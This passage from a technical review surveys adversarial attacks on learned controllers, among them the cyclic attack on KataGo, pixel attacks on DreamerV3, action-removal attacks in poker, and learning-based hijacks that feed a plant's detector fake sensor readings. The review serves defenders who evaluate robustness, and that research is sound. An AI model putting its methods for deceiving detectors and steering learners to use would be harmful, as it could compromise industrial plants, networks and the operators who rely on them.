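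On the opponent's turns, ordinary search uses the same rule in reverse. It assumes that the opponent will find good replies, so it discards any trap that a good player would avoid. The modified search draws a move from KataGo's own network on those turns, so it can find traps that KataGo will fall for. This models KataGo as if it did no search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

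An attacker with random initial weights would lose every game against the finished version of KataGo, so training starts against an early, weak version. The attacker moves on to a stronger version once it wins more than half its games. After the attacker passes the last version, KataGo's search increases in stages up to 131,072 visits.

The first attack Wang and colleagues found won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones. Some people suspected that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing after the game which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play and that it had trained under these scoring rules.

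They then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new one, which found the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

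| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search makes KataGo lose less often, but it still loses most games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on few games, so the 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%, and the apparent decline from 82% could be chance. If the players draw lots for colours, the game value in Go is a win rate of 1/2 by symmetry, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is about 0.47 or more, out of a possible 0.5.

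The attacker wins through a trick rather than skill at Go, and it has no other way to win if the trick fails. Human amateurs beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the paper, includes four games that the attacker lost, each by between 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Timbers and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero, and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low partly because the attacker's search still models its opponent as KataGo.

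People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have used the cyclic attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A defender who looked only at the 6.1% and 3.5% figures would have badly underestimated how widely Go programs share this weakness.

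### Attack cost as a share of training compute

Anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, so Wang and colleagues measure the attacker's training as a share of KataGo's. They estimate that KataGo's training would have taken at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor. On the same measure, the passing attack took 20.4 days (0.13%) and the cyclic attack took 2,223 days (14.0%).

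Most of that last figure wasn't needed to beat the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. An earlier version of the cyclic attacker won 64.6% of those games after training with 4.7% as much compute as KataGo, and 94% after training with 7.6%. The final version won 95.7%. The win rate had nearly levelled off at this search setting, and much of the later training was against KataGo with far more search.

The attacker's share also depends on the unit. The cyclic attacker trained on about 1 million games and KataGo on 57 million, so the attacker's share is less than 2% when measured in games. Games against a KataGo that searches deeply take a lot of compute, which a count of games doesn't reflect. Gleave and colleagues' figure of less than 3% counts time steps, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14%.

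These shares also leave out the search for good training settings. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings in addition to manual tuning. If each had run for the full 20 million steps, the search would have used 2 billion steps, more than the training of any single controller they attacked. They reused the chosen settings across controllers, so the amount of tuning per attack falls as the number of attacks grows. A defender estimating the effort needed for a first attack should include all of the tuning.

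A small share can still be a large amount of money, and vice versa. Training one of the robot attackers took about 8 hours on four processor cores, which almost anyone can afford. The cyclic attack was expensive to find, but a good Go player can now learn it by studying some games. The training cost therefore matters mostly for the first attacker, since later ones can read a description of the attack.

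### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends these tests to attackers that are neither opponents nor teammates of the controller. The attackers control neutral soldiers in battles from the video game StarCraft II or neutral cars in the driving simulator Highway-env, and they influence the controller only through the shared environment. During training, they observe part of the scene at each step and are told at the end of the episode whether the controller completed its task.

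To turn that single result into a reward for every step, Peng and colleagues train a network with memory, $M$, to minimise

$$\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{l} M(o_t)\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the episode's outcome, $l$ is its length and $o_t$ is what the attackers observe at step $t$. The network learns to divide the final reward among the steps. On four StarCraft maps, the controllers' win rates fell from between 0.95 and 1.0 to 0.10 or less. On a highway with three controlled cars, three attacking cars and two others, the rate fell from 1.0 to 0.12. At an intersection with one controlled car it fell from 0.72 to 0.28.

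The comparison with a conventional attacker reward makes it less likely that the extra soldiers and cars caused trouble just by being there. On a map with eight soldiers a side, attackers trained with the conventional reward lowered the win rate by 20% on average, compared with 80% for the new method. On the highway, the figures were 25% and 90%. On the hardest map, however, both methods lowered the win rate by 90%.

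These results are harder to interpret than those for Go because nobody knows the game value. Three hostile cars may be able to block an intersection against any driver. In that case the controller would have a high worst-case loss but low exploitability, and better training wouldn't help much. Peng and colleagues report no test like the one with the blinded runner, which showed that the robot contest was winnable.

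*CIVA* attacks DreamerV3, a controller that learns a model of its environment from images and carries a memory of past frames. The memory tends to dilute changes to any single frame, so the attack keeps pushing in consistent directions over time. It has two stages:

1. Before deployment, the attacker runs the controller and computes, for each of 600 frames, the pixel changes that most reduce the controller's own estimate of its future reward. It then extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise those changes.
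2. During the attack, it searches only for the best mixture of the 32 patterns instead of adjusting all 12,288 pixel values separately. It also smooths the mixture from one frame to the next.

This attacker uses the controller's gradients instead of reinforcement learning, but the test otherwise follows the same procedure. The baselines are five earlier attacks with the same pixel limit and access. In a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the controller's reward by 26.07%, from 952 to 704, while the best baseline reduced it by 23.25%. In the video game Pong, the attack lowered the controller's score from 21 to 3, while the best baseline lowered it to 7.

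The consistent directions account for most of the effect in the walking task. Replacing the extracted patterns with 32 random ones reduced the reward by only 6.90%, and searching separately over all pixels in each frame reduced it by 12.61%. However, the advantage over the best baseline in that task is small and was measured over five episodes per attack. The Pong result is clearer, but the controller was still ahead with a score of 3, since a Pong score is the difference in points between the two players and can go as low as −21.

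*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses, always leaving at least one. A failed motor or a withdrawn software interface could have a similar effect. The main experiments use versions of Leduc poker with more and more cards. The player first learns by self-play and keeps learning while the attacker trains, so this isn't a test of a fixed controller. The baseline is an attacker that removes actions at random.

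| Game | Situations the player can face | Reward per hand, no attack | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| Leduc-5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| Leduc-10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| Leduc-20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the player loses 4.8 times as much per hand under learned removal as under random removal. The learned attacker chooses its moments well. If it forces action $a_f$ in situation $h$, the damage is roughly

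$$\rho(h)\,\bigl[Q(h,a^*) - Q(h,a_f)\bigr],$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$, $Q$ is the expected reward from an action and $a^*$ is the best one. The attacker does most damage in situations that arise often and in which the remaining option is much worse than the best.

Kujur checked that the learned attacker's advantage over random removal in ordinary Leduc didn't come simply from removing actions in more situations. When random removal affected the same number of situations, the player lost 1.03 per hand, compared with 2.32 under learned removal. Seeing the player's private card helps the attacker but isn't essential, since the player still lost 1.71 against an attacker limited to public information. The advantage of learned removal is less consistent outside poker. In a chase on a small grid, learned removal lowered the reward from 0.70 to −0.58, while random removal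 lowered it to 0.04. In a contest to collect resources, learned removal lowered the reward only slightly more than random removal did (0.13 versus 0.10).

Removing actions changes the game, so these losses don't all come from bad play. If an attacker in the guarding game can remove the option of guarding the larger target, the loss is 2 a round and no training can reduce it. The defender would have to protect its actions from being removed, for example with a backup guard.

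### How a test can mislead

An attacker can get stuck in a local optimum, a tactic that small changes don't improve even though a very different tactic would do more damage. Its learning curve then levels off, just as it would if the attacker had found the best response. The clearest sign of this problem is that another opponent does better, as in sumo, where ordinary opponents outperformed the trained attacker against two of the controllers.

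The game value provides another check when it is known. Against the guard who protects the larger target with probability 0.6, an attacker who settles on the smaller target causes a loss of 0.6. That is below the game value of 2/3, so it can't be the worst case. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo, so any attacker that wins fewer hasn't found the best response.

Trying different methods and starting points helps because different attacks fail in different cases. Of the five baseline attacks in *CIVA*, MAD was the strongest in Pong, where it lowered the score by 66.67%, but it lowered the reward in the walking task by only 1.84%. An attack that applies a fixed pattern to every frame was the strongest baseline in the walking task but lowered the Pong score by only 14.29%. A defender who tested with only one of these two attacks would have thought one of the controllers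 fairly safe.

In one Go experiment, Wang and colleagues started the attacker from an early version of KataGo instead of from random weights. The attacker found a different flaw, which the patch had created by preventing KataGo from passing in positions where passing was the right move. Against KataGo without the patch, the attacker lost.

A test can also go wrong by reusing attackers that the defence has already trained against. A large gap between the results of old and fresh attackers is a sign of this. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its attacker, and the attacker's success rate fell from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the original had before the extra training, this time by tripping the runner. KataGo's developers saw a similar result after they retrained it on cyclic positions.

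Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with PATROL, a defence that trains the controller against an attacker. On a map with one soldier on each side, the defended controller won 82% of the time against the attacker it was trained against and 38% against retrained attackers. They also changed the density of attackers between the two tests, so that change may explain part of the drop.

If the training budget is too small, the attacker's success is usually still rising when training ends. Stopping the cyclic attack at 4.7% of KataGo's training compute would have given a win rate of 64.6% instead of about 95%. On the eight-soldier map, training took 2 million episodes to converge with Peng and colleagues' reward and 18 million with the conventional reward, so a budget that is enough for one method can be far too small for another. Defenders should plot the attacker's success against the amount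 of training and continue until the curve levels off.

An attacker with a small budget sometimes does barely better than chance. In Kuhn poker, an even simpler game than Leduc, Kujur gave the learned attacker a short training run and let it interfere in three situations. The player lost 0.22 per hand, compared with 0.19 under random removal and 0.29 under a simple rule that picked the situations with the highest estimated damage. When a hand-written rule matches or beats the trained attacker, the attacker probably needs more training.

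The attacker can also use too little computation during play. When KataGo used 8 visits, the passing attacker won 15% of games when it modelled KataGo as a player with no search, and 88% when it modelled KataGo's search in full. The attacker's learned weights were the same in both cases, so the lower win rate came entirely from its poor predictions of KataGo's moves. Repeating the test with a better model of the controller reveals this problem, while further training at the same setting may not.

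Training the attacker with a single random seed can't show how much the result depends on luck. In the guarding game, an attacker who tries each target 20 times against the 0.6 guard picks the wrong one about one time in five. Across several seeds, this luck appears as a wide spread between runs. The defender needs both the attacker's best run, because the worst-case loss depends on it, and the median, because it shows how reliably an attacker could repeat the result.

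Even five seeds may be too few. If one training run in five finds a flaw, a single run misses it 80% of the time and five runs miss it 33% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. The runs also have to be independent. In *CIVA*, the average Pong score is a whole number for all six attacks, which would be unlikely for averages of five separate games. Unless the figures are rounded, the five games under each attack may have been nearly identical. Publishing the result of each run would show whether they were.

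## Attackers that learn a model and a policy at the same time

The attackers that trained against KataGo could practise on a copy of the controller for as long as they liked. An intruder in a factory or power network usually has no copy. It has to work out how the plant and its controller behave by watching them run, and then decide when it knows enough to strike. Such an attacker works in a loop:

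1. Observe the signals it can reach.
2. Fit a model of the plant and the controller to those observations.
3. Plan the attack that would do best if the model were correct.
4. Carry out part of the plan.
5. Compare the results with the model's predictions, refit the model and plan again.

More observation improves the plan but delays the attack, and any probing may reveal the attacker. How much observation is worthwhile depends on how long the attack can last. In the guarding game, an attacker who picks a target at random against the 0.6 guard gains an average of 0.7 a round, since the larger target yields 0.8 and the smaller 0.6. Another attacker first watches 20 rounds, then hits the larger target if the guard stood there in fewer than two-thirds of them. It chooses correctly 75% of the time and averages 0.75 a round once it starts attacking. Watching lowers the attacker's total from 70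 to 60 if the defender changes policy after 100 rounds, but raises it from 700 to 735 if the policy lasts 1,000 rounds.

### Learning one unknown number in a linear plant

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse this trade-off in a plant whose state is a single number:

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k.$$

Here $U_k$ is the control signal, $W_k$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$, and the gain $a$ sets how strongly the current state affects the next. The controller knows $a$, while the attacker knows everything in the equation except $a$. The attacker is on the network between the plant and the controller, where it can read and replace both the sensor readings and the control signals.

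For the first $L$ steps the attacker only listens. It then estimates $a$ by least squares:

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_k (X_{k+1}-U_k)X_k}{\sum_k X_k^2}.$$

After that it hijacks the plant. It sends harmful commands to the real plant and feeds the controller fake readings from a simulated one:

$$V_{k+1} = \hat a V_k + U_k + \tilde W_k,$$

where $\tilde W_k$ has the same distribution as the real disturbance. The simulated plant responds to the controller's commands, which a recording of old readings could not do.

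The detector knows $a$, so it can subtract the predictable part of each reading $Y_{k+1}$. In normal operation the remainder, $Y_{k+1}-aY_k-U_k$, is just the disturbance. During a hijack it is $\tilde W_k + (\hat a - a)V_k$. The detector averages the squared remainder over $T$ steps and shuts the plant down if the average falls outside $\sigma^2 \pm \delta$. In a long test, the average under attack approaches

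$$\sigma^2 + \frac{(\hat a - a)^2}{\beta},$$

where $1/\beta$ is the average squared fake reading. The attacker therefore escapes detection if its error $|\hat a - a|$ is less than $\sqrt{\delta\beta}$. In one of the simulated plants, with $a = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this allows an error of about 0.3 in either direction.

Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a long test, an attacker using least squares deceives the detector with probability at least

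$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta\beta)^{L/2}}.$$

If $\delta\beta = 0.1$, this guarantees the attacker nothing during the first 14 steps of listening. The guaranteed success rate rises to 23% after 20 steps, 82% after 50 and 98% after 100.

They also prove an upper bound that applies to any method of estimating $a$. If $a$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, the probability of deception is at most

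$$\frac{I + 1}{\log_2\left(R/\sqrt{\delta\beta}\right)},$$

where $I$ is the number of bits of information about $a$ that the attacker's observations contain. The denominator is roughly the number of bits needed to locate $a$ precisely enough. The bound is loose when the attacker already has a fair idea of $a$. With $R = 0.9$ and $\delta\beta = 0.11$, the values in the paper's own comparison, it allows a 69% success rate to an attacker who has observed nothing. Simply guessing $\hat a = 0$ would succeed 37% of the time.

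In simulations, an attacker who learned a model from 8 steps of listening outperformed a replay attacker, who played back 20 steps of recorded readings. Even a poor model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a longer recording.

### How long a hijack can last

In a follow-up paper, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) ask how long the attacker can keep the deception going. Their results also cover plants with many state variables, where a matrix replaces $a$.

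Their detector uses a sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, it compares how likely the readings so far would be under a hijack and in normal operation, and it decides once the logarithm of that ratio reaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer mistakes. In the one-variable plant, each fake reading adds on average

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat a - a)^2 V_k^2\right]}{2\sigma^2}$$

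to the evidence. The expected detection time is about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ divided by this amount. Suppose the disturbance has variance 1, the fake readings have a mean square of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. An attacker whose estimate is off by 0.1 then lasts about 1,400 steps, while one whose estimate is off by 0.2 lasts about 350. (The test favours the defender, since it requires knowing how the fake readings are distributed.)

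The squared error of a least-squares estimate is roughly proportional to $1/L$ after $L$ steps of listening, so an attacker who listens twice as long can stay hidden about twice as long. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker must listen for at least on the order of $D/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to stay hidden for $D$ steps, and that this order is enough for an attacker using least squares. The attacker can also keep refining its estimate during the hijack because it still sees how the real plant responds.

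The defender can shorten the hijack by driving the plant harder, since an error in $\hat a$ shows up more clearly in larger readings. Under a condition on the control policy, detecting the attacker within $D$ steps takes average control energy of at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}{(\hat a - a)^2 D}.$$

Halving the detection time therefore doubles the minimum energy. The defender doesn't know when a hijack will begin, so it has to spend this energy all the time.

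False alarms are another drawback. Rangi and colleagues call the false-alarm rate negligible in a simulation with $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a test of 800 steps. But an average of 800 squared disturbances has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/800} = 0.05$, so it falls outside $1 \pm 0.1$ in about 5% of tests with no attacker present. Few operators would accept that rate if every alarm shut down the plant.

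In both papers' simulations, the attacker's success rate falls as the defender adds more random noise to the control signal. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute this to worse estimates of $a$, although they warn that strong noise can also speed up learning. Rangi and colleagues attribute it to larger fake readings. The least-squares formula supports Rangi and colleagues' explanation, because bigger swings in the state make the estimate more accurate. For an attacker who sees the whole control signal, however, the two effects should roughly cancel. Noise that makes the state's variance ten times as large cuts the squared error of the estimate to about a tenth, but makes the squared fake readings about ten times as large. A defender should therefore test added noise on its own plant before relying on it.

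A watermark is a secret random pattern in the control signal that the detector checks for in the readings. It fails completely against this attacker, because the attacker sees the pattern and reproduces it in the fake readings.

### Camouflaging the plant while the defender learns

Sometimes the defender doesn't know the plant either. Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, consider a defender who learns a controller for the plant

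$$\dot x = Ax + Bu$$

without knowing the matrices $A$ and $B$. The goal is a feedback rule $u = -Kx$ that minimises a weighted total of state deviations and control effort. To learn $K$, the defender excites the plant with varied test signals and records the response. An eavesdropper learns most during this period, because the same signals reveal $A$ and $B$.

An attacker who knows $A$ and $B$ exactly can mount a covert attack. It adds a harmful signal to the control input, simulates the effect of that signal alone, and subtracts the simulated effect from the sensor readings. In a linear plant the effects of separate inputs add up, so the controller receives the same readings it would have without the attack.

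The defence is to disguise the plant during learning. The defender adds a secret signal $\psi$, which depends on the time and the state, at a point inside the actuator that the attacker can't reach:

$$\dot x = Ax + B(u + \psi), \qquad \|\psi\| \le \gamma\|x\|.$$

An attacker who records only $u$ and $x$ fits a model to the disguised plant. If $\psi = f(t)x$, for example, its estimate of $A$ may be close to $A + Bf(t)$. The defender measures $\psi$ and includes it in its calculation. Mukherjee and Adetola prove that, given enough varied data, the defender recovers the same optimal $K$ as without the disguise. When the attacker later tries a covert attack, its simulation no longer matches the plant, and the difference appears in the sensor readings.

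The disguise slows learning. With $n$ state variables and $m$ control inputs, the defender must estimate $n(n+1)/2 + 2nm$ unknowns instead of $n(n+1)/2 + nm$. In a simulated power grid with four generators, the number rose from 200 to 264, and the defender collected data for 8 seconds instead of 5. A few entries of the learned $K$ were 2–3% off, but the controller performed as well as the undisguised one. In a smaller network of six agents, the two versions of $K$ agreed to four decimal places.

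The defender also needs a protected place to inject $\psi$ and a secure way to measure it. Limiting $\psi$ to a multiple of the state doesn't guarantee stability by itself, because $\psi$ can grow as the state grows. Mukherjee and Adetola suggest using a plant simulator or past measurements to check that the state will stay bounded.

The simulations don't show how well the disguise works against an attacker who keeps learning. In the six-agent network, the attacker is given a wrong model instead of fitting one, and it never refits. The model's error is twice what the disguise would cause at time 0. A real attacker could notice that the plant responds differently than its model predicts and correct the model, so the disguise may only delay a covert attack.

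### Conjectural online learning

In the cases so far, the attacker models the plant but the defender doesn't model the attacker. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025), both sides learn models and policies during the same engagement. Each side has a conjecture, a probabilistic and possibly wrong model of the opponent and the system. The paper gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Many organisations responded to it as ransomware, but its purpose was destruction.

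Their game takes place in a computer network with $N$ servers. The state is the number of servers the attacker has compromised. At each step, the attacker either waits or tries to compromise another server, which succeeds with probability $p_A$. The defender either waits or recovers all the servers, which interrupts service. The defender's cost rises with the number of compromised servers and with each recovery. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only alerts from an intrusion detection system. The attacker also knows the defender's conjectures and could use this knowledge to steer what the defender learns.

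The method, conjectural online learning, repeats the following steps for the defender:

1. Receive new alerts.
2. Update the probability of each candidate model of the system and of each candidate value for how far ahead the attacker plans.
3. Draw one model and one planning horizon at random according to those probabilities.
4. Update the belief about how many servers are compromised.
5. Predict what an attacker with that horizon would do.
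6. Choose an action by planning ahead against the predicted attacker.

The attacker does much the same, although it sees the state and doesn't have to guess the defender's horizon.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. If $\rho_{t-1}(\theta)$ is the probability of model $\theta$ before the new information $i_t$ arrives, and $b_{t-1}$ is the defender's belief about the state, then

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{P(i_t \mid \theta, b_{t-1})\,\rho_{t-1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(i_t \mid \theta', b_{t-1})\,\rho_{t-1}(\theta')}.$$

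One of the experiments has only two candidate models, which differ in the alerts that clients and attackers trigger. In the quiet model, clients trigger a medium-priority alert 10% of the time and a high-priority alert 5% of the time, while the attacker triggers each 30% of the time. In the noisy model, clients trigger each kind 30% of the time, while the attacker triggers medium alerts 10% of the time and high alerts 80% of the time. If clients and attackers send equal amounts of traffic, the probability that a given piece of traffic comes from the attacker is:

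| Alert | Under the quiet model | Under the noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 20% |
| Medium | 75% | 25% |
| High | 86% | 73% |

A medium alert is therefore a good reason to block the sender under the quiet model but a poor one under the noisy model. The alerts also help the defender choose between the models. A high alert has probability 0.175 under the quiet model and 0.55 under the noisy one. If the two models start out equally likely, one high alert raises the probability of the noisy model to 76%, and a second raises it to 91%.

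The planning step is called rollout. The defender starts with a simple base strategy and searches for the best actions over the next $\ell$ steps, assuming that it will return to the base strategy afterwards:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+\ell-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+\ell-1}\gamma^{j-t}c(S_j,a_j) + \gamma^{\ell}\,\bar J(B_{t+\ell})\right].$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step, $S_j$ is the state, and $\bar J(B_{t+\ell})$ is the expected cost of continuing with the base strategy from the belief reached after $\ell$ steps. The defender takes only the first action, then updates its conjectures and plans again.

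According to the conjectured model, rollout never does worse than the base strategy. If the conjecture also predicts the game correctly for $\ell$ steps, Hammar and colleagues show that the remaining gap from the best response is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the base strategy's gap. This can be a weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor falls below 1 only when the defender plans at least 29 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

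### Berk-Nash equilibrium

As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on the models that best fit the observations. Hammar and colleagues measure the fit of a model $\bar\theta$ by

$$K(\bar\theta,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(i\mid\theta,b)}{P(i\mid\bar\theta,b)}\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the true model and $\nu$ describes how often each belief has occurred. A smaller $K$ means a better fit. They prove that the defender's probabilities concentrate on the candidates with the smallest $K$, provided that the true system doesn't change.

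If the strategies settle down as well, they reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which has three properties:

- each side's strategy is a best response given its conjectures, its planning horizon and its base strategy;
- each side gives weight only to the candidate models that fit its observations best;
- the pattern of beliefs that arises during play stays the same over time.

The players may never reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because a stable pattern of beliefs doesn't always exist. If their conjectures predict observations perfectly and both sides plan infinitely far ahead, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of the game; otherwise, both players' models can be wrong.

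For example, suppose the guard in the guarding game protects the larger target with probability 0.6, and the attacker sees where the guard stood after each round. The attacker considers only two possibilities for this probability, 0.3 and 0.7. Its observations fit 0.7 better, so it becomes certain of 0.7 and always hits the smaller target. The defender considers only an attacker who hits the larger target one time in three. Against that attacker, the defender would lose the same amount on average wherever the guard stood, so it has no reason to change.

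Both sides' models are wrong, but neither side changes its strategy. The attacker gains 0.6 per round but could gain 0.8 by switching targets. The defender loses 0.6 per round but could reduce the loss to 0 by always guarding the smaller target. A new attacker that considers a wider range of models would find the better target.

In one such case in the intrusion experiments, the true probability that an attack succeeds is 1, but the defender's candidates run only from 0 to 0.8. With a single server, the best-fitting candidate is 0.8. If the defender could see the result of each attack, it would take 36 successful attacks to make 0.8 ten times as probable as 0.75. More data wouldn't correct the error, because 1 isn't among the candidates, and the defender would eventually be certain that one attack in five fails.

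*Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to games in which both sides have private information. A player should then consider what the opponent believes, what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. To avoid these nested beliefs, each player predicts the opponent's actions as if the opponent held the same belief about the state as the player. The opponent's true strategy can then fit the observations worse than a false one, so Bayes' rule may favour the false one even if the player's candidate strategies include the true one.

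### The intrusion-response experiments

Hammar and colleagues ran their experiments on simulations based on measurements from a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. When the defender knew the system but not whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, it identified the correct number after 5 time steps. It took 18 time steps to determine whether the network had 9 or 12 clients. In both experiments, the defender's cost rose with the error in its conjecture. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities the defender assigned to its conjectures never settled.

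They compared the method with reinforcement learning in which each side repeatedly trains a best response to the other. The defender's expected cost kept oscillating under that training, much as the two sides of the guarding game chase each other between targets. Under conjectural online learning it was far more stable. The time to converge depended mainly on how many planning horizons the defender considered:

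| Method | Planning horizons considered | Models considered | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectural online learning | 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Conjectural online learning | 8 | 1 | 137.3 |
| Conjectural online learning | 1 | 192 | 29.9 |
| Conjectural online learning | 4 | 192 | 194.6 |
| Proximal policy optimisation against a fixed attacker | – | – | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | – | – | about 919 |
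| Fictitious play | – | – | about 4,800 |

In fictitious play, each side responds to the other's average past behaviour, and the neural version does this with neural networks. Hammar and colleagues caution that the convergence times aren't directly comparable. Both kinds of fictitious play aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is harder to reach than a Berk-Nash equilibrium with limited planning. Faster convergence does little for the defender if the resulting equilibrium is based on a false model.

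The last experiment, run on the virtual network itself, compared conjectural online learning with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system. One version of Snort blocked senders that triggered high-priority alerts, and another blocked those that triggered medium-priority alerts. Conjectural online learning was among the best both at letting clients through and at blocking the attacker. Snort's high-priority version was also among the best at letting clients through, and its medium-priority version at blocking the attacker. However, this attacker followed a fixed policy of always attacking, so the result doesn't measure the defender's worst-case loss.

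The alert patterns in this experiment changed from the quiet model to the noisy one at step 50, and Hammar and colleagues report that the method adapted. Bayes' rule can be slow to adapt because new evidence must first outweigh the evidence for the old model. If clients and attackers send equal amounts of traffic, the 49 steps before the change favor the quiet model so strongly that returning to even odds takes about 45 more steps on average. During that time the defender would often block clients for medium alerts, which the attacker now rarely triggers.

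### Attacks and defences that both train by reinforcement learning

Both sides can also adapt without fitting explicit models of each other. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train both attacks on classifiers and active defences that change how the system responds to queries. The attacker sees only the classifier's decisions and searches for an input it will misclassify. Active defences helped against such attacks, but attackers trained against these defences could evade them, so the defences had to adapt too.

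The study's targets are classifiers, which label inputs and don't control a plant. A wrong label doesn't change the next input the way a bad control action changes the plant's next state. The study still supports testing adaptive defences against adaptive attackers, but its success rates don't carry over to learned controllers.

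## Attackers that steer a controller that is still learning

A frozen controller always responds to the same history in the same way, but one that keeps learning in deployment changes with its experience, part of which the attacker supplies. The attacker can therefore target the learning rule as well as the controller's current behavior. An attacker who knows the rule can choose each attack partly for how it will change the controller's later behavior. In conjectural online learning the defender models its attacker, but many learning controllers treat the attacker as part of the environment.

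### Adding the defender's estimates to the state

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps an estimate of how well each action works in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards the latest result. In independent Q-learning, each player does this as if there were no other players. The guarding game has only one state, so the defender needs just one estimated loss $\hat\ell(b)$ for each guard position $b$. If it guards position $b$ and suffers loss $\ell$, the update is

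$$\hat\ell(b) \leftarrow \hat\ell(b) + \alpha\,\bigl(\ell - \hat\ell(b)\bigr),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The other estimate stays the same. The defender usually picks its next action at random, with lower estimated losses more likely:

$$\pi(b) = \frac{e^{-\hat\ell(b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'} e^{-\hat\ell(b')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the defender explores. When $\tau$ is near zero, the defender almost always takes the action with the lower estimate, and when $\tau$ is high, it chooses almost evenly between the actions.

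Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, consider an attacker who knows the game and the learning rule and sees both sides' actions after each round. The attacker can't read the defender's estimates, but it can run the same updates on a copy. The defender's past affects its behaviour only through those estimates, so they can serve as the state of a Markov decision process. If the attacker takes action $a$, its value satisfies

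$$V(\hat\ell) = \max_a \sum_b \pi(b)\,\bigl[L(b,a) + \gamma V(\hat\ell^{\,a,b})\bigr],$$

where $L(b,a)$ is the defender's loss and $\hat\ell^{\,a,b}$ is the set of estimates after the update. The first term in the brackets is the immediate gain and the second is the value of what the defender will believe next. If the plant has a state of its own, the attacker tracks that as well. This restores the reduction to a decision process, which broke down for learning controllers when the state contained only the plant.

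Hiding the starting estimates is weak protection, because each update of an estimate multiplies any error in the attacker's copy by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.05, 45 updates shrink the error to a tenth. Some learners are even easier to track. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies opponents whose next move depends only on how often the other player has used each action, so an attacker can track them by counting its own actions.

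### Several rounds against a Q-learning guard

Suppose the defender uses a step size of 0.2, starts with both estimates at 0, and guards the target with the lower estimated loss, or the larger target in a tie. The attacker works out which target the defender will guard and hits the other one.

| Round | Estimated loss, guarding larger | Estimated loss, guarding smaller | Guard's position | Attacker hits | Loss |
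|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Larger | Smaller | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | Smaller | Larger | 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Larger | Smaller | 1 |
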